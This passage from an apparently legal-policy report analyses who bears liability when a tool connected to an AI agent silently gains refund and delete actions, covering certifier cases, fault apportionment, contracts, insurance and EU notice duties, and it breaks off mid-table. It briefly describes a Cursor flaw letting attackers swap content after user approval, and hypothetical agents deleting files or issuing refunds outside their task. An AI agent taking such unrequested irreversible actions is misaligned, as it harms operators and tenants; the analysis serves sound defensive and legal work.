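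The requirement of physical harm is a greater obstacle. Physical harm includes property damage, but whether deleted files qualify is disputed, as it is under the economic loss rule, and misdirected refunds do not qualify. For purely financial loss, the agency would have to rely on section 552 of the same Restatement. That section covers information carelessly given to guide others in their business, but only if the supplier meant to guide the claimant or a limited group that includes the claimant. A certificate written for the tool's business customers could therefore support a claim by the agency, but probably not one by the tenants.

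### The Good Housekeeping seal

The California Court of Appeal's *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969) concerned a woman who bought shoes and slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day. The shoes carried the seal of Hearst's magazine *Good Housekeeping*. She alleged that Hearst had not tested the shoes or had tested them carelessly.

The court allowed her claim for negligent misrepresentation to continue. Hearst had endorsed the shoes for its own economic gain and to encourage the public to buy them, so it had to take ordinary care in issuing its seal, even though it had no contract with her. The case was still at the pleading stage, so the court did not decide whether Hearst had been careless.

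Hearst promised a replacement or refund in its seal, and the court held that this did not limit a claim for injury. The ruling does not necessarily defeat Anthropic's newer statement that verification is not a security audit, because that statement concerns what the reviewer examined rather than what a customer would get if the product was defective. What the reviewer examined affects whether the assurance was false at all.

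The court also refused to hold Hearst strictly liable, because the seal implied at most that Hearst had examined samples and found the general design and materials satisfactory, not that it vouched for each pair. This limit is important for software. An untested pair of shoes normally has the same design as the tested sample, so a buyer can still learn something about it from the test. The letting agency's update changed the design itself, so a test of the read-only version provides no information about a refund action that did not exist yet.

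A certifier that names the version and date it examined has a good defence when a later version causes harm. Its defence is weaker if it issued an undated mark for "the tool" and knew the provider would keep displaying the mark next to each new version.

A company that only lists or advertises a product is harder to sue. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of a claim against a magazine over a product it had advertised, and observed that *Hanberry* was the only reported California decision to have held a publisher liable in that way. A Community label is closer to the advertisement, and a Verified checkmark is closer to the seal in *Hanberry*. But Hearst sold both advertising and the use of its seal, whereas Anthropic takes no payment for recommending tools. Anthropic benefits less directly, because a larger choice of tools makes Claude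 more useful to paying customers.

### When the certifier learns of a change

In *FNS Mortgage Service Corp. v. Pacific General Group*, a California case, a certifier found a problem with plastic pipes it had already approved. IAPMO, a plumbing association, had allowed a manufacturer to put the association's mark on the pipes. In March 1985 an inspection found that the pipes did not meet the required dimensions and contained reprocessed material. In May IAPMO suspended use of the mark on the failing pipes for 30 days, but it also renewed the listing for a year. It removed the pipes from its list in November, only because the manufacturer had not paid its inspection fees.

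Defective pipe ended up in a complex of 384 apartments. The appeal court reversed the summary judgment that had ended the claim, according to the opinion on Leagle. A tool reviewer would fail in a comparable way by detecting an unapproved refund action in a scan and leaving the old approval mark in place. A duty to act on what the reviewer has found is easier to justify than a duty to keep looking.

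The litigation over French breast implants tested how thoroughly a certifier must investigate. The manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), had certification from the German company TÜV Rheinland but filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. More than 300,000 women received them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France court finds TÜV Rheinland negligent in certifying faulty breast implants*.

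The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that such a certifier has no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. It must, however, take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not comply. DW's *European court rules women have little chance of compensation* (2017) reported the ruling as clearing TÜV Rheinland. Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, more accurately described it as clarifying the certifier's role without deciding whether it was liable. National courts still had to do that, and they disagreed:

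| Court | Result for TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|
| Aix-en-Provence, February 2021 | liable to more than 13,000 women |
| Paris, May 2021 | negligent, but not liable for implants before September 2006 |
| German courts, to November 2023 | claims dismissed in more than 240 decisions |

DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the court in Aix-en-Provence reasoned that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. After the Paris ruling, TÜV Rheinland said that tracking down fraud was not its role. The German total comes from TÜV Rheinland's own account, *PIP breast implants* (2023), which adds that Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts also rejected claims. The French cases went to the country's highest court, which ruled in May 2023, so the 2021 appeal rulings may not be final.

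The letting agency's provider included its new actions in the public tool list under accurate names, so a certifier that had promised continuing surveillance could not defend itself, as TÜV Rheinland did, by pointing to fraud. It could have found the change with a single request for the tool list. A certifier that had agreed only to examine one version would have had no reason to make that request.

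### The employee who clicked "approve"

After a loss, an operator may want to blame the employee who approved the tool or confirmed the agent's action. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the person nearest to an automated system, despite having little control over what happened, can absorb the blame for its failure and so protect the system and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

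An employee at the letting agency who connected the tool would fit this description. The employee approved two reading actions. The update then added two more under the same approval, and nobody showed the employee the new list.

A similar problem affected the coding editor Cursor in 2025. Researchers at the security company Check Point found that an attacker could replace harmless content after a user had approved it, without triggering a new approval request (Art, 2025, *npm supply chain attacks, Amazon Bedrock security, and MCP vulnerabilities*). Reading more carefully before approving would not have helped the user, because the harmful content was not there yet.

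Prompts for individual actions at least describe something that is about to happen, but Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. That rate makes a click weak evidence of a considered decision, though it does not prove carelessness, since most requests may have deserved approval.

People struggle to stay attentive when harmful requests are rare. If an agent asks for approval 60 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the employee meets a harmful one about every 17 days. In between, the employee sees no harm from approving requests and would only delay the work by refusing them. An employer that designs a job this way can expect its staff to stop reading the prompts, a habit known as *approval fatigue*.

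The tool provider may affect whether a prompt appears. Anthropic requires providers to label tools as read-only or destructive, and Claude can use those labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. Depending on the customer's settings, read-only tools can run without it. If the letting agency's provider had wrongly labelled "issue refund" as read-only, even an attentive employee might not have had a chance to stop the refund.

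An approval carries more weight when the person saw the new ability and had a real choice. Suppose the agency used a custom server in ChatGPT, and its administrator opened the updated list, saw "issue refund" switched off and turned it on. The administrator made an informed decision, and the expansion was no longer silent. An approval carries less weight if someone chose "always allow" for the whole tool a year earlier, because they weren't deciding about refunds.

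Even an informed decision is mainly evidence against the agency. The tenants can sue the agency as the employer without proving which employee was at fault. They could sometimes sue the employee too, but an office worker is unlikely to have 360,000 euros. The agency may also struggle to recover the money from the employee. German labour courts, for example, do not make employees pay for slight carelessness at work, and usually divide the loss when it was more than slight but not gross carelessness.

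Unlike the employee, the agency could change the conditions in which its staff gave approvals. For example, it could give one person enough time to read the prompts. Disciplining the employee would not change those conditions, and a replacement would face the same prompts with the same information.

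## Dividing the loss among several responsible parties

If the tool provider, the operator, the reviewer and the model developer all face valid claims, a court has to divide the loss among them. It decides whose conduct caused the loss and how much the injured person may collect from each. The parties can then claim from one another, and their contracts and insurance may change who finally pays.

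### Causation with several contributors

Courts usually start with the *but-for test*, under which a party's conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. More than one party can meet this test. The letting agency's refunds required both the provider's new action and the agency's broad credential, so neither company can deny being a cause by pointing to the other.

A party may be careless without causing the harm. Suppose a certifier skipped an inspection that would have covered only how the tool encrypts data. The inspection would not have revealed the refund action, so skipping it did not cause the harm.

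The test gives the wrong answer when a second cause would have produced the same harm. If two of the agency's tools gained a delete action in the same week, the agent might have used either one, so the tenants would have lost their files even without the update to the tool it used. American courts generally still treat the tool that did the damage as a cause. Otherwise its provider could escape liability because someone else's update was also dangerous.

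A cause may also be too remote if a court finds that a later act was so unexpected that it broke the chain of causation. American lawyers call such an act a *superseding cause*. The outcome depends largely on whether the later act belongs to the risk that made the earlier conduct careless. If a criminal breaks into a provider's poorly protected publishing account and releases a hostile version of its tool, the crime does not free the provider from liability, because good protection is meant to prevent such break-ins. Article 13 of the European Union product liability law discussed above, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), likewise keeps a manufacturer fully liable to the injured person when a third party's act contributed to the damage.

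An agent's odd choice is even less likely to break the chain of causation. For example, an employee might ask the agent to check whether tenants' account numbers are valid, and the agent might test them by sending each account a refund. Wrong payments are the obvious danger of giving an unsupervised agent access to money, even if nobody would have predicted that method. But if someone spent a mistaken refund on a car and then injured a pedestrian while driving it, the injury would be too remote.

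California's AB 316 bars defendants from blaming the AI itself. In *Acting with AI*, a Stanford University proposal for allocating liability for agents, Yao (2026) sees the law as a move away from the idea that an autonomous act breaks the chain of causation. Yao adds that even if agent failures are foreseeable in general, this does not show how to divide fault among several parties.

### Collecting the whole loss or only a share

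Under *joint and several liability*, the injured person can collect the whole loss from any liable party. That party can then seek *contribution*, also called *recourse*, from the others. Under *several-only liability*, each party owes the injured person only its own share. *Comparative fault* is the method of setting the shares. It also reduces a claimant's compensation by their own share of the fault.

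For the letting agency's case, assume the following shares. They illustrate the method and predict no judgment.

| Party | Assumed fault | Share of the tenants' 60,000 euros | Share of the agency's 300,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | 50% | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| Letting agency | 35% | 21,000 | 105,000 |
| Reviewer | 10% | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Model developer | 5% | 3,000 | 15,000 |

When dividing fault, American courts consider how aware each party was of the risk and how strongly its conduct contributed to the harm. They have little experience doing this for AI. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, in August 2025, a Florida jury assigned about a third of the fault for a fatal crash to Tesla, whose Autopilot software was in use, and the rest to the driver. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes the case as the first in which a US jury held a maker liable for an Autopilot-related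 crash.

The calculation for the tenants assumes that they did nothing wrong and that all four parties are liable to them. Under joint and several liability, the tenants can demand all 60,000 euros from the agency, although its share is 21,000. The agency can then seek the other 39,000 from the provider, the reviewer and the developer. The tenants could instead collect everything from the developer, which has the smallest share but may have the most money. The developer would then have to recover 57,000 euros from the others.

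### Joint liability and recourse in the EU

When several companies are liable for the same damage under the European Union's Directive, they can be held jointly and severally liable. A company that has paid the injured person can seek recourse from the others under national law.

The letting agency is not liable under the Directive because it only used the tool, so any joint liability with the provider has to come from other law. German law, for example, makes those responsible for the same wrongful damage joint debtors. The General Data Protection Regulation may lead to the same result if the agency decided how to use the tenants' data and the provider processed it for the agency. If both are responsible for the damage, each is liable to the tenants for all of it.

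Under the Directive, a company that sells an agent with somebody else's tool built in may agree by contract not to seek recourse from the tool's maker, provided that the maker was a small enterprise when it placed the tool on the market. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 employees and meets a financial limit. If the document tool's maker had such an agreement, the seller would have to absorb the maker's 30,000-euro share of the loss. These agreements protect small software firms from ruinous claims, but they also remove one reason for those firms to be careful.

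### How American states differ

Some states let the tenants collect the full loss from the agency, while others limit them to the agency's share. The table assumes that a state's ordinary fault rules apply to lost files.

| State | Rule for financial loss | Most the tenants could collect from the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | joint and several | 60,000 |
| California | joint and several, but several-only for non-economic harm such as distress | 60,000 |
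| Illinois | joint and several for a defendant with at least 25% of the fault | 60,000 |
| Texas | joint and several only for a defendant with more than 50% | 21,000 |
| Florida | several-only in most negligence cases | 21,000 |

In Texas, the provider owes the tenants only 30,000 euros because its share of the fault is exactly 50 per cent. If its share were 51 per cent, it would owe them the full 60,000.

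States also differ in how they divide the cost among defendants. Massachusetts ignores degrees of fault at this stage and normally uses equal shares. If the agency paid the tenants there, it could seek 15,000 euros from each of the other three parties. The model developer would then pay five times what it would pay based on its assumed share of fault.

A settlement can also change how much the tenants can claim from the remaining parties. If the reviewer settles with them for 2,000 euros, some states subtract that payment from the tenants' claim, which leaves 58,000. Others subtract the reviewer's whole share, which leaves 54,000, so the tenants bear the 4,000-euro shortfall. In litigation with many defendants, such as the MOVEit cases, claimants need to know which rule applies before accepting an offer.

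### When a hostile provider has vanished

The provider might instead be a criminal who published the tool under a false name and has disappeared. If the shares stay the same, nobody can collect the provider's 30,000 euros, and the result depends on who has to absorb that loss.

| Rule | Agency bears | Reviewer bears | Developer bears | Tenants lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several; the agency pays and absorbs the missing share | 51,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
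| Joint and several; the other three split the missing share by fault | 42,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Several-only | 21,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |

A court would probably give the criminal a larger share, because deliberate harm is worse than carelessness. If that share rose to 80 per cent in a several-only system, the tenants could collect only 12,000 euros from everyone else. Florida's courts avoid this result by refusing to compare a careless party's fault with a deliberate wrongdoer's. Texas allows a jury to assign a share to an unidentified criminal.

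Joint and several liability is fairer to the tenants, who had no influence over the tool, the credential or the model. But a developer with 5 per cent of the fault may have to pay everything simply because it is solvent. A threshold like the one in Illinois is a reasonable compromise. It would protect the developer and the reviewer, while the agency, whose broad credential made the loss possible, would still have to pay the tenants in full.

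### Caps, disclaimers and indemnities

A contract can change these results, but generally only for the parties that agreed to it. A *cap* limits how much one party can recover from another. With a *disclaimer*, a party declines to make a promise or excludes its liability altogether. An indemnity, like those in the tool directories' terms, shifts the cost of outsiders' claims from one party to another. The letting agency accepted the provider's terms when it subscribed, so those terms can limit the agency's claim but not the tenants'.

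Liability caps are common in AI contracts. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article for Stanford's CodeX centre, uses data from the contract-rating company TermScout to compare AI vendors' contracts with online software contracts generally.

| Term | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
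| Vendor promises that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Vendor commits to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

The promise about documentation would especially help the letting agency if the provider's documentation described the tool as read-only. Only 33 per cent of AI vendors in Mack's data offered an indemnity for third-party intellectual property claims, and that indemnity would not cover deleted files.

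These figures show how often a term appears, not how high the caps are. Mack describes the data as a sampling of contracts and does not give the number of AI vendors. The figures also cover AI vendors in general, but a company that makes a document tool may use ordinary software terms.

Customers with bargaining power can negotiate higher limits. *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026), guidance from the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests keeping ordinary defects under the general cap and setting separate or higher caps for risks such as data protection and confidentiality. An article in the National Law Review describes *supercaps*, which multiply the general cap for particular types of harm, such as data breaches or harm to third parties. The agency's misdirected refunds might fit neither category, because the money was its own and no data leaked. The agency would need wording that expressly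 covers losses from new actions it has not approved.

Many American courts refuse to apply a liability cap to gross negligence or deliberate harm, and German law does not let a party exclude liability in advance for its own deliberate acts. An honest provider that released a working refund action without telling anyone may have been careless, but gross negligence would be harder to prove.

### How the clauses affect the agency's own loss

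The agency bears 35 per cent of the fault, so it deducts 105,000 euros from its 300,000-euro claim. That leaves 195,000 to recover from the other three parties, if each owes the agency only its own share.

Suppose the provider's contract caps its liability at 24,000 euros, a year's fees at 2,000 a month. The provider's share of the loss is 150,000, so the agency bears the remaining 126,000.

| Clauses that hold | Agency recovers | Agency bears |
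|---|---|---|
| None | 195,000 | 105,000 |
| Provider's cap | 69,000 | 231,000 |
| Provider's cap, and the reviewer's and developer's disclaimers | 24,000 | 276,000 |

The agency recovers 8 per cent of its loss with all the clauses in force, although other parties were responsible for 65 per cent of it. A supercap of five times the general cap would raise the provider's payment to 120,000 euros if its wording covered the refunds, leaving the agency to bear 180,000 euros.

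The calculation simplifies the law on the agency's own carelessness. The agency would probably have to sue in contract to recover purely financial loss, and American courts often do not reduce a contract claim for the claimant's carelessness, although German courts can. If the agency sued for negligence instead, its 35 per cent share would reduce its claim in most American states, but in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia its carelessness would usually defeat the claim entirely.

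The same clauses may limit what the agency can recover after it compensates the tenants. If the cap covers recourse claims and the 24,000 euros have already gone towards the refunds, the provider owes nothing more. If the disclaimers cover recourse as well, the agency bears 336,000 of the 360,000 euros.

If the tenants instead sued the provider first, they could collect the full 60,000 euros under joint and several liability, regardless of the cap, and the provider could seek only 21,000 from the agency. The agency would save 39,000 euros because of a choice by the tenants, who have no reason to care about its contract.

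### What insurers exclude and require

Insurance could cover some of what remains, but ordinary policies are poorly suited to it. Liability insurance pays for claims by other people, such as the tenants, but not normally for the agency's own misdirected refunds. A standard American general liability policy covers injury and damage to tangible property, which does not include electronic data, so it might not pay for the tenants' files even without an AI exclusion.

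Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from policies that used to cover it by default. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this default cover "silent AI". In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons explains that the definition includes systems that learn from data and can create text or code, so a language model that writes tool calls would probably qualify. But the provider's update was ordinary software, so an insurer and its customer could disagree over whether the loss arose out of AI or the update.

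It is unclear how many policies now contain these exclusions. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of insurers' requests. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. In an article that Carrier Management (2026) republished, the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin expects rapid adoption, although she thinks some insurers might hold back because broad exclusions would make their policies less attractive.

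Professional liability insurance would more naturally cover the tenants' claim. But the insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for this type of policy. According to the National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, it applies to AI use "by any person or entity", so it could exclude a claim even if another company ran the AI.

Cyber insurance has a different gap. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that most cyber policies are written for a security event, such as unauthorised access, but an agent can cause a loss using access its operator deliberately gave it. The letting agency's credential was valid throughout, so the agency's insurer could argue that no security event occurred. Most cyber insurers were clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions, but some might treat a costly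 decision by an agent that worked as designed as outside cyber cover. The hostile provider's victims would have a better claim, because a malicious update looks more like an attack.

Silent expansion also creates a problem for insurers, because an update to a hosted tool reaches every customer at once and one mistake could lead to thousands of similar claims. Claims Journal reports that insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model or platform causes losses at many organisations. A widely used tool could also cause such losses.

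CSIS reports that Beazley's underwriters ask about AI governance as a condition of cover, and that specialist AI policies pay at most 25 to 50 million dollars per customer. That would be ample for a letting agency, if it could afford the premium. The start-up Harbor plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad calls and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, reports a warning from the insurance broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective.

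### Using the agent's log to divide responsibility

Yao proposes a more systematic way to decide who should answer for an agent's act. The proposal draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people plan and act together, and asks where the agent left the plan that its user had authorised. A court would take the harmful step, not the incident as a whole, and put four questions to the log of the agent's work:

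1. Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had received?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one or one affecting third parties, without asking for confirmation?

Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor if the harmful step was an unauthorised way of pursuing the user's goal. A customer who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's careless methods. Responsibility would fall on the developer or deployer that left the agent's abilities unconstrained. If the agent pursued a different goal, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons work for a private errand, which American law calls a *frolic*. The user would then not be liable for the agent's conduct, and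 the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. When a person controls an AI system step by step, ordinary product liability applies.

Yao applies the test to a case in which a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao treats this as an unauthorised means to an authorised goal. The "developer, tool provider, or deployer" may be liable if the system had no spending limits, restricted permissions or confirmation step. A user who knowingly gave the agent general authority to make payments may share the fault.

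This is the only place where Yao assigns possible liability to a tool provider, and Yao does not separate the provider's share from the developer's or deployer's, or consider a tool that changes after approval. At the letting agency, the answer to the third question depends on the date, because the declared capabilities did not include refunds when the agency approved the tool, and the update added them. A court would need the old tool definition as well as the log of the agent's work.

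The test would also treat the agency's two losses differently. If an employee asked the agent to return deposits, the refunds served that goal, and the contractor comparison applies. If the employee asked only for a list of incomplete documents, deleting those files looks like a frolic, and the model developer could become liable for all 60,000 euros instead of its assumed 3,000. That result doesn't reflect the agency's own carelessness in issuing a credential that allowed deletions. In ordinary employment law, an employer isn't liable for what an employee does on a frolic, but it remains liable for its own negligence.

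Yao's categories are also hard to apply to the agency because it is both the user, whose staff gave the agent tasks, and the deployer, which connected the tool and granted the credential. The contractor comparison protects the agency from liability in one of these roles but exposes it to liability in the other.

Yao acknowledges several limits. The proposal relies mainly on American law, and nobody has tested it against court decisions. The company that controls the log may also be a likely defendant, so Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose log is missing or incomplete. The test can help a court explain why one party deserves a larger share of the loss, but the court would still have to choose the percentage.

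Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard is more useful when an update silently expands an agent's reach. It would require confirmation before high-risk acts and periodic checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. Those checks could include renewing the agent's permissions. Either measure might have stopped the letting agency's refunds, regardless of who had added the refund action.

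Other proposals rely less on finding fault. Haykel discusses giving companies immunity from lawsuits in exchange for measures such as outside audits, and compensating victims through no-fault funds. Immunity would leave the tenants worse off if a well-audited provider still released a harmful update. A fund would help the tenants most when the provider has vanished, because they could recover their 60,000 euros without proving anyone's share of the blame. But a fund that charged every tool provider the same amount would give them no financial reason to announce a new action before switching it on.

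## Choosing who must give notice of a change

Liability rules determine who pays for the letting agency's losses. A duty to give notice would apply earlier, requiring someone to tell the agency that its tool was about to gain a refund action. EU law already contains several duties to announce particular kinds of change to software and digital services, but none clearly covers a tool that gains a new action.

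### Duties that already exist

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to covering the letting agency's case. If the provider hosts the tool and handles tenants' documents for the agency, it is a *processor*, a company that handles personal data on another's behalf. Under Article 28(2), a processor needs the customer's written permission to pass data to another company, called a sub-processor. If the customer has given general permission, the processor must tell the customer before adding or replacing a sub-processor, so that the customer can object. The GDPR does not specify what happens after an objection, so the contract usually settles whether the processor must drop the change or the customer may leave.

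The agency might have received a notice under this rule, but only incidentally. A provider that adds refunds may need a payment company to carry them out, and if that company handles tenants' names and account numbers as a sub-processor, the provider would have to announce it in advance. But the notice might contain little more than the company's name, and the agency would have to infer that the tool could now pay money out. Deleting files requires no new company, so the provider could add that action without giving notice. The rule also doesn't apply to a developer who supplies an installed package but never handles the data.

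Banks, insurers and other financial firms have extra protection under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Under Article 30, their contracts with technology suppliers must describe all the functions the supplier provides and require advance notice of any plan to change where it processes data. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also require the supplier to report anything that might materially affect its ability to deliver the agreed service.

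Suppose a bank used the letting agency's document tool. If the contract described the tool as read-only, the bank could more easily argue that refunds were outside the agreed service. The reporting terms would help less, because they concern a supplier that may deliver less than it promised, while this supplier added a function. The bank could use its contractual exit rights or negotiate a specific clause on new actions. A small letting agency has neither DORA's protection nor a bank's bargaining power.

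The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), usually called the Digital Content Directive, regulates changes to software and online services supplied to consumers over time. Under Article 19, a trader may make changes beyond those needed to keep the product in working order only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason. The trader must tell the consumer clearly about the change and may not charge for it. If the change more than slightly harms the consumer's access or use, the trader must also explain it reasonably far in advance, in a lasting form such as an email. The consumer then has 30 days to end the contract free of charge, unless the trader lets them keep the unmodified version at no extra cost.

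The letting agency is a business, so it cannot rely on this rule. A consumer with the same tool might not get advance notice either. The trader could argue that adding a refund action has no negative impact on use, because every existing function still works. If that argument succeeded, the trader would still have to inform the consumer clearly, but Article 19 would not require it to do so before the change.

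### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product, or that a severe security incident has affected the product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to limit the harm. If it doesn't inform them in time, the national cybersecurity response team may do so.

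Manufacturers have had to make these reports since 11 September 2026, according to *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, a page by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that the duty covers products of any age, including those the manufacturer no longer supports.

These rules cover hijacked tools well. An incident is severe if it can lead to malicious code running on a user's systems, so if hostile versions of Postman's server appeared today, Postman would probably have to warn its users as soon as it knew. But the letting agency's provider would see its own update as a successful release, not an incident. Even if a court treated the file deletions as a severe incident, the provider's duty to warn would begin only when it learned of them.

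Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026). From then on, manufacturers must provide security updates separately from updates that add functions, where technically feasible. According to the preamble, users should not have to install new functions to receive security fixes. An agency with an installed package could then accept the fixes and decline the refund function.

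However, the manufacturer may not have to offer that choice. After a substantial modification, it can limit security fixes to the newest version if existing customers can switch without paying for that version or for adapting their systems. The refund update is probably such a modification, so the agency might have to give up security fixes to keep the old version.

A certifier may hear about such a change when customers do not. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that uses an outside body to assess its product should notify that body of any change that might lead to a substantial modification. One of its examples of a feature update that could qualify is the addition of a new input element, which resembles the "shell" field in Desktop Commander. Customers receive only general instructions, supplied with the product, on how changes to it can affect the security of their data, and these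 need not describe any particular release.

The Cyber Resilience Act also leaves out many hosted tools. It covers remote processing only if a product's manufacturer developed the processing, or had it developed, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. For example, the Act covers both a phone app and the server that the app's maker runs for it. It probably does not cover a document service that customers connect to other companies' agents, unless the provider also supplies software that depends on the service. The Act excludes open-source software that its maker does not monetise, and hosting packages does not by itself make a registry a distributor.

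### Written agreements under the AI Act

Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and anyone who supplies a tool used in it to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the system's provider needs to comply with the Act. This is the version consolidated in July 2026, shown in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*.

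The rule does not mention updates, but a company can hardly keep its system compliant if one of its tools could gain a delete action without warning. A sensible agreement would therefore require advance notice and let the company refuse or postpone the change.

The letting agency would probably not benefit, because its agent is unlikely to be high-risk and the high-risk rules do not apply yet. Even if the agency had bought a finished high-risk agent, the tool supplier would inform the seller, and someone would still have to tell the agency.

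Article 25(4) exempts suppliers that make tools publicly available under a free and open-source licence. Under the Act's preamble, such exemptions should not cover AI components that earn their supplier money, so a company that gives away a tool to promote a paid service may not be exempt.

The Brussels think tank CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles defined in the Act. For example, a company whose customers can connect its agent to any of thousands of tools through MCP cannot negotiate with every supplier. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, and a standard clause on new actions would spare the parties much of that negotiation.

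| Rule | Who must tell whom | When | What the recipient may do | Would it have covered the letting agency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 28(2) | a processor tells its customer about a new sub-processor | before the change | object | only if the update involved a new sub-processor |
| DORA, Article 30 | a technology supplier tells a financial firm about moved data or threats to the service | before a move; otherwise as the contract provides | use contractual exit rights | no, it is not a financial firm |
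| Digital Content Directive, Article 19 | a trader tells a consumer about a modification | in advance if the impact is negative and more than minor | leave within 30 days if so | no, it is a business |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | a manufacturer tells authorities and users about exploited weaknesses and severe incidents | after learning of them | take protective measures | probably not |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | a tool supplier tells the provider of a high-risk system what they have agreed | as agreed | as agreed | probably not, unless its agent was high-risk |

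These laws mostly protect customers against a worse service, a security failure or an unfamiliar company handling their data. An update made in good faith that adds a working function causes none of these problems by itself, so the supplier may not have to announce it under any of the five rules. In the United States, no general federal statute requires software suppliers to announce new functions to business customers. An American letting agency would have to rely on its contract and the duty to warn under state law.

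### Finding the cheapest way to prevent the harm

Lawmakers who want to close this gap have to decide who should give notice. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and later a judge, proposed a useful test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The law should place the cost of an accident on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. Applied to a notice duty, the aim is to minimise

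*total cost* = *N* + *H*,

where *N* is the cost of giving and using the notice and *H* is the expected harm that remains.

Suppose a tool has 1,000 business customers and its provider can describe a new release for 200 euros. If each customer has to investigate the release instead, at 50 euros each, they spend 50,000 euros in total, or 250 times as much, because they all repeat the same work. With only four customers, the two costs would be equal.

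The remaining harm also matters, since a cheap notice that nobody reads prevents nothing. Assume that 100 of the 1,000 customers have credentials that already permit the new action. Each of these has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 360,000 euros, so the expected harm is 36,000 euros if nobody does anything. Assume also that:

- a customer's own check prevents 90 per cent of its expected harm
- half of all customers read a general announcement, at a cost of 4 euros each, and this halves the total expected harm
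- the provider can identify the 100 exposed customers for another 300 euros

| Arrangement | Cost of notice and checks | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | 0 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Every customer checks the release | 50,000 | 3,600 | 53,600 |
| The provider makes a general announcement | 2,200 | 18,000 | 20,200 |
| The provider alerts the 100 exposed customers, and each of them checks | 5,500 | 3,600 | 9,100 |

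Under these assumptions, it costs more to require every customer to check than to do nothing. The general announcement is worthwhile if it prevents more than about 6 per cent of the expected harm. The cheapest arrangement is for the provider to explain the change and the exposed customers to decide how to respond.

The figures are invented, and different ones could change the ranking. If the expected harm were 3,600 euros instead of 36,000, doing nothing would be the cheapest option, because even the general announcement would bring the total to 4,000. This is a reason to limit the duty to changes that could cause serious harm. The advantage of describing the release once depends less on the figures, since it applies to any tool with more than a few customers.

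Calabresi's test is mainly about who should bear the cost of accidents. If the provider had to pay for every loss that a notice would have prevented, it could decide whether to spend the 200 euros. But a provider that has excluded its liability by contract saves 200 euros by staying silent, while its customers bear the loss. A legal duty to give notice is then more useful than the threat of a damages claim.

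Providers often advertise major new features, such as refunds, and might object that they therefore need no legal duty to announce them. But an advertisement is unlikely to mention that existing credentials already permit the feature, and few companies would advertise a new input like "shell".

### Comparing the candidates

The party chosen to give notice should know about the change, understand its consequences and be able to reach someone who can act. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that the law should hold a party accountable only if it has both knowledge and control. When an update silently expands an agent's reach, knowledge and control are usually split between the parties.

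| Candidate | Knows of the change | Knows what it means for a particular agent | Can reach the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
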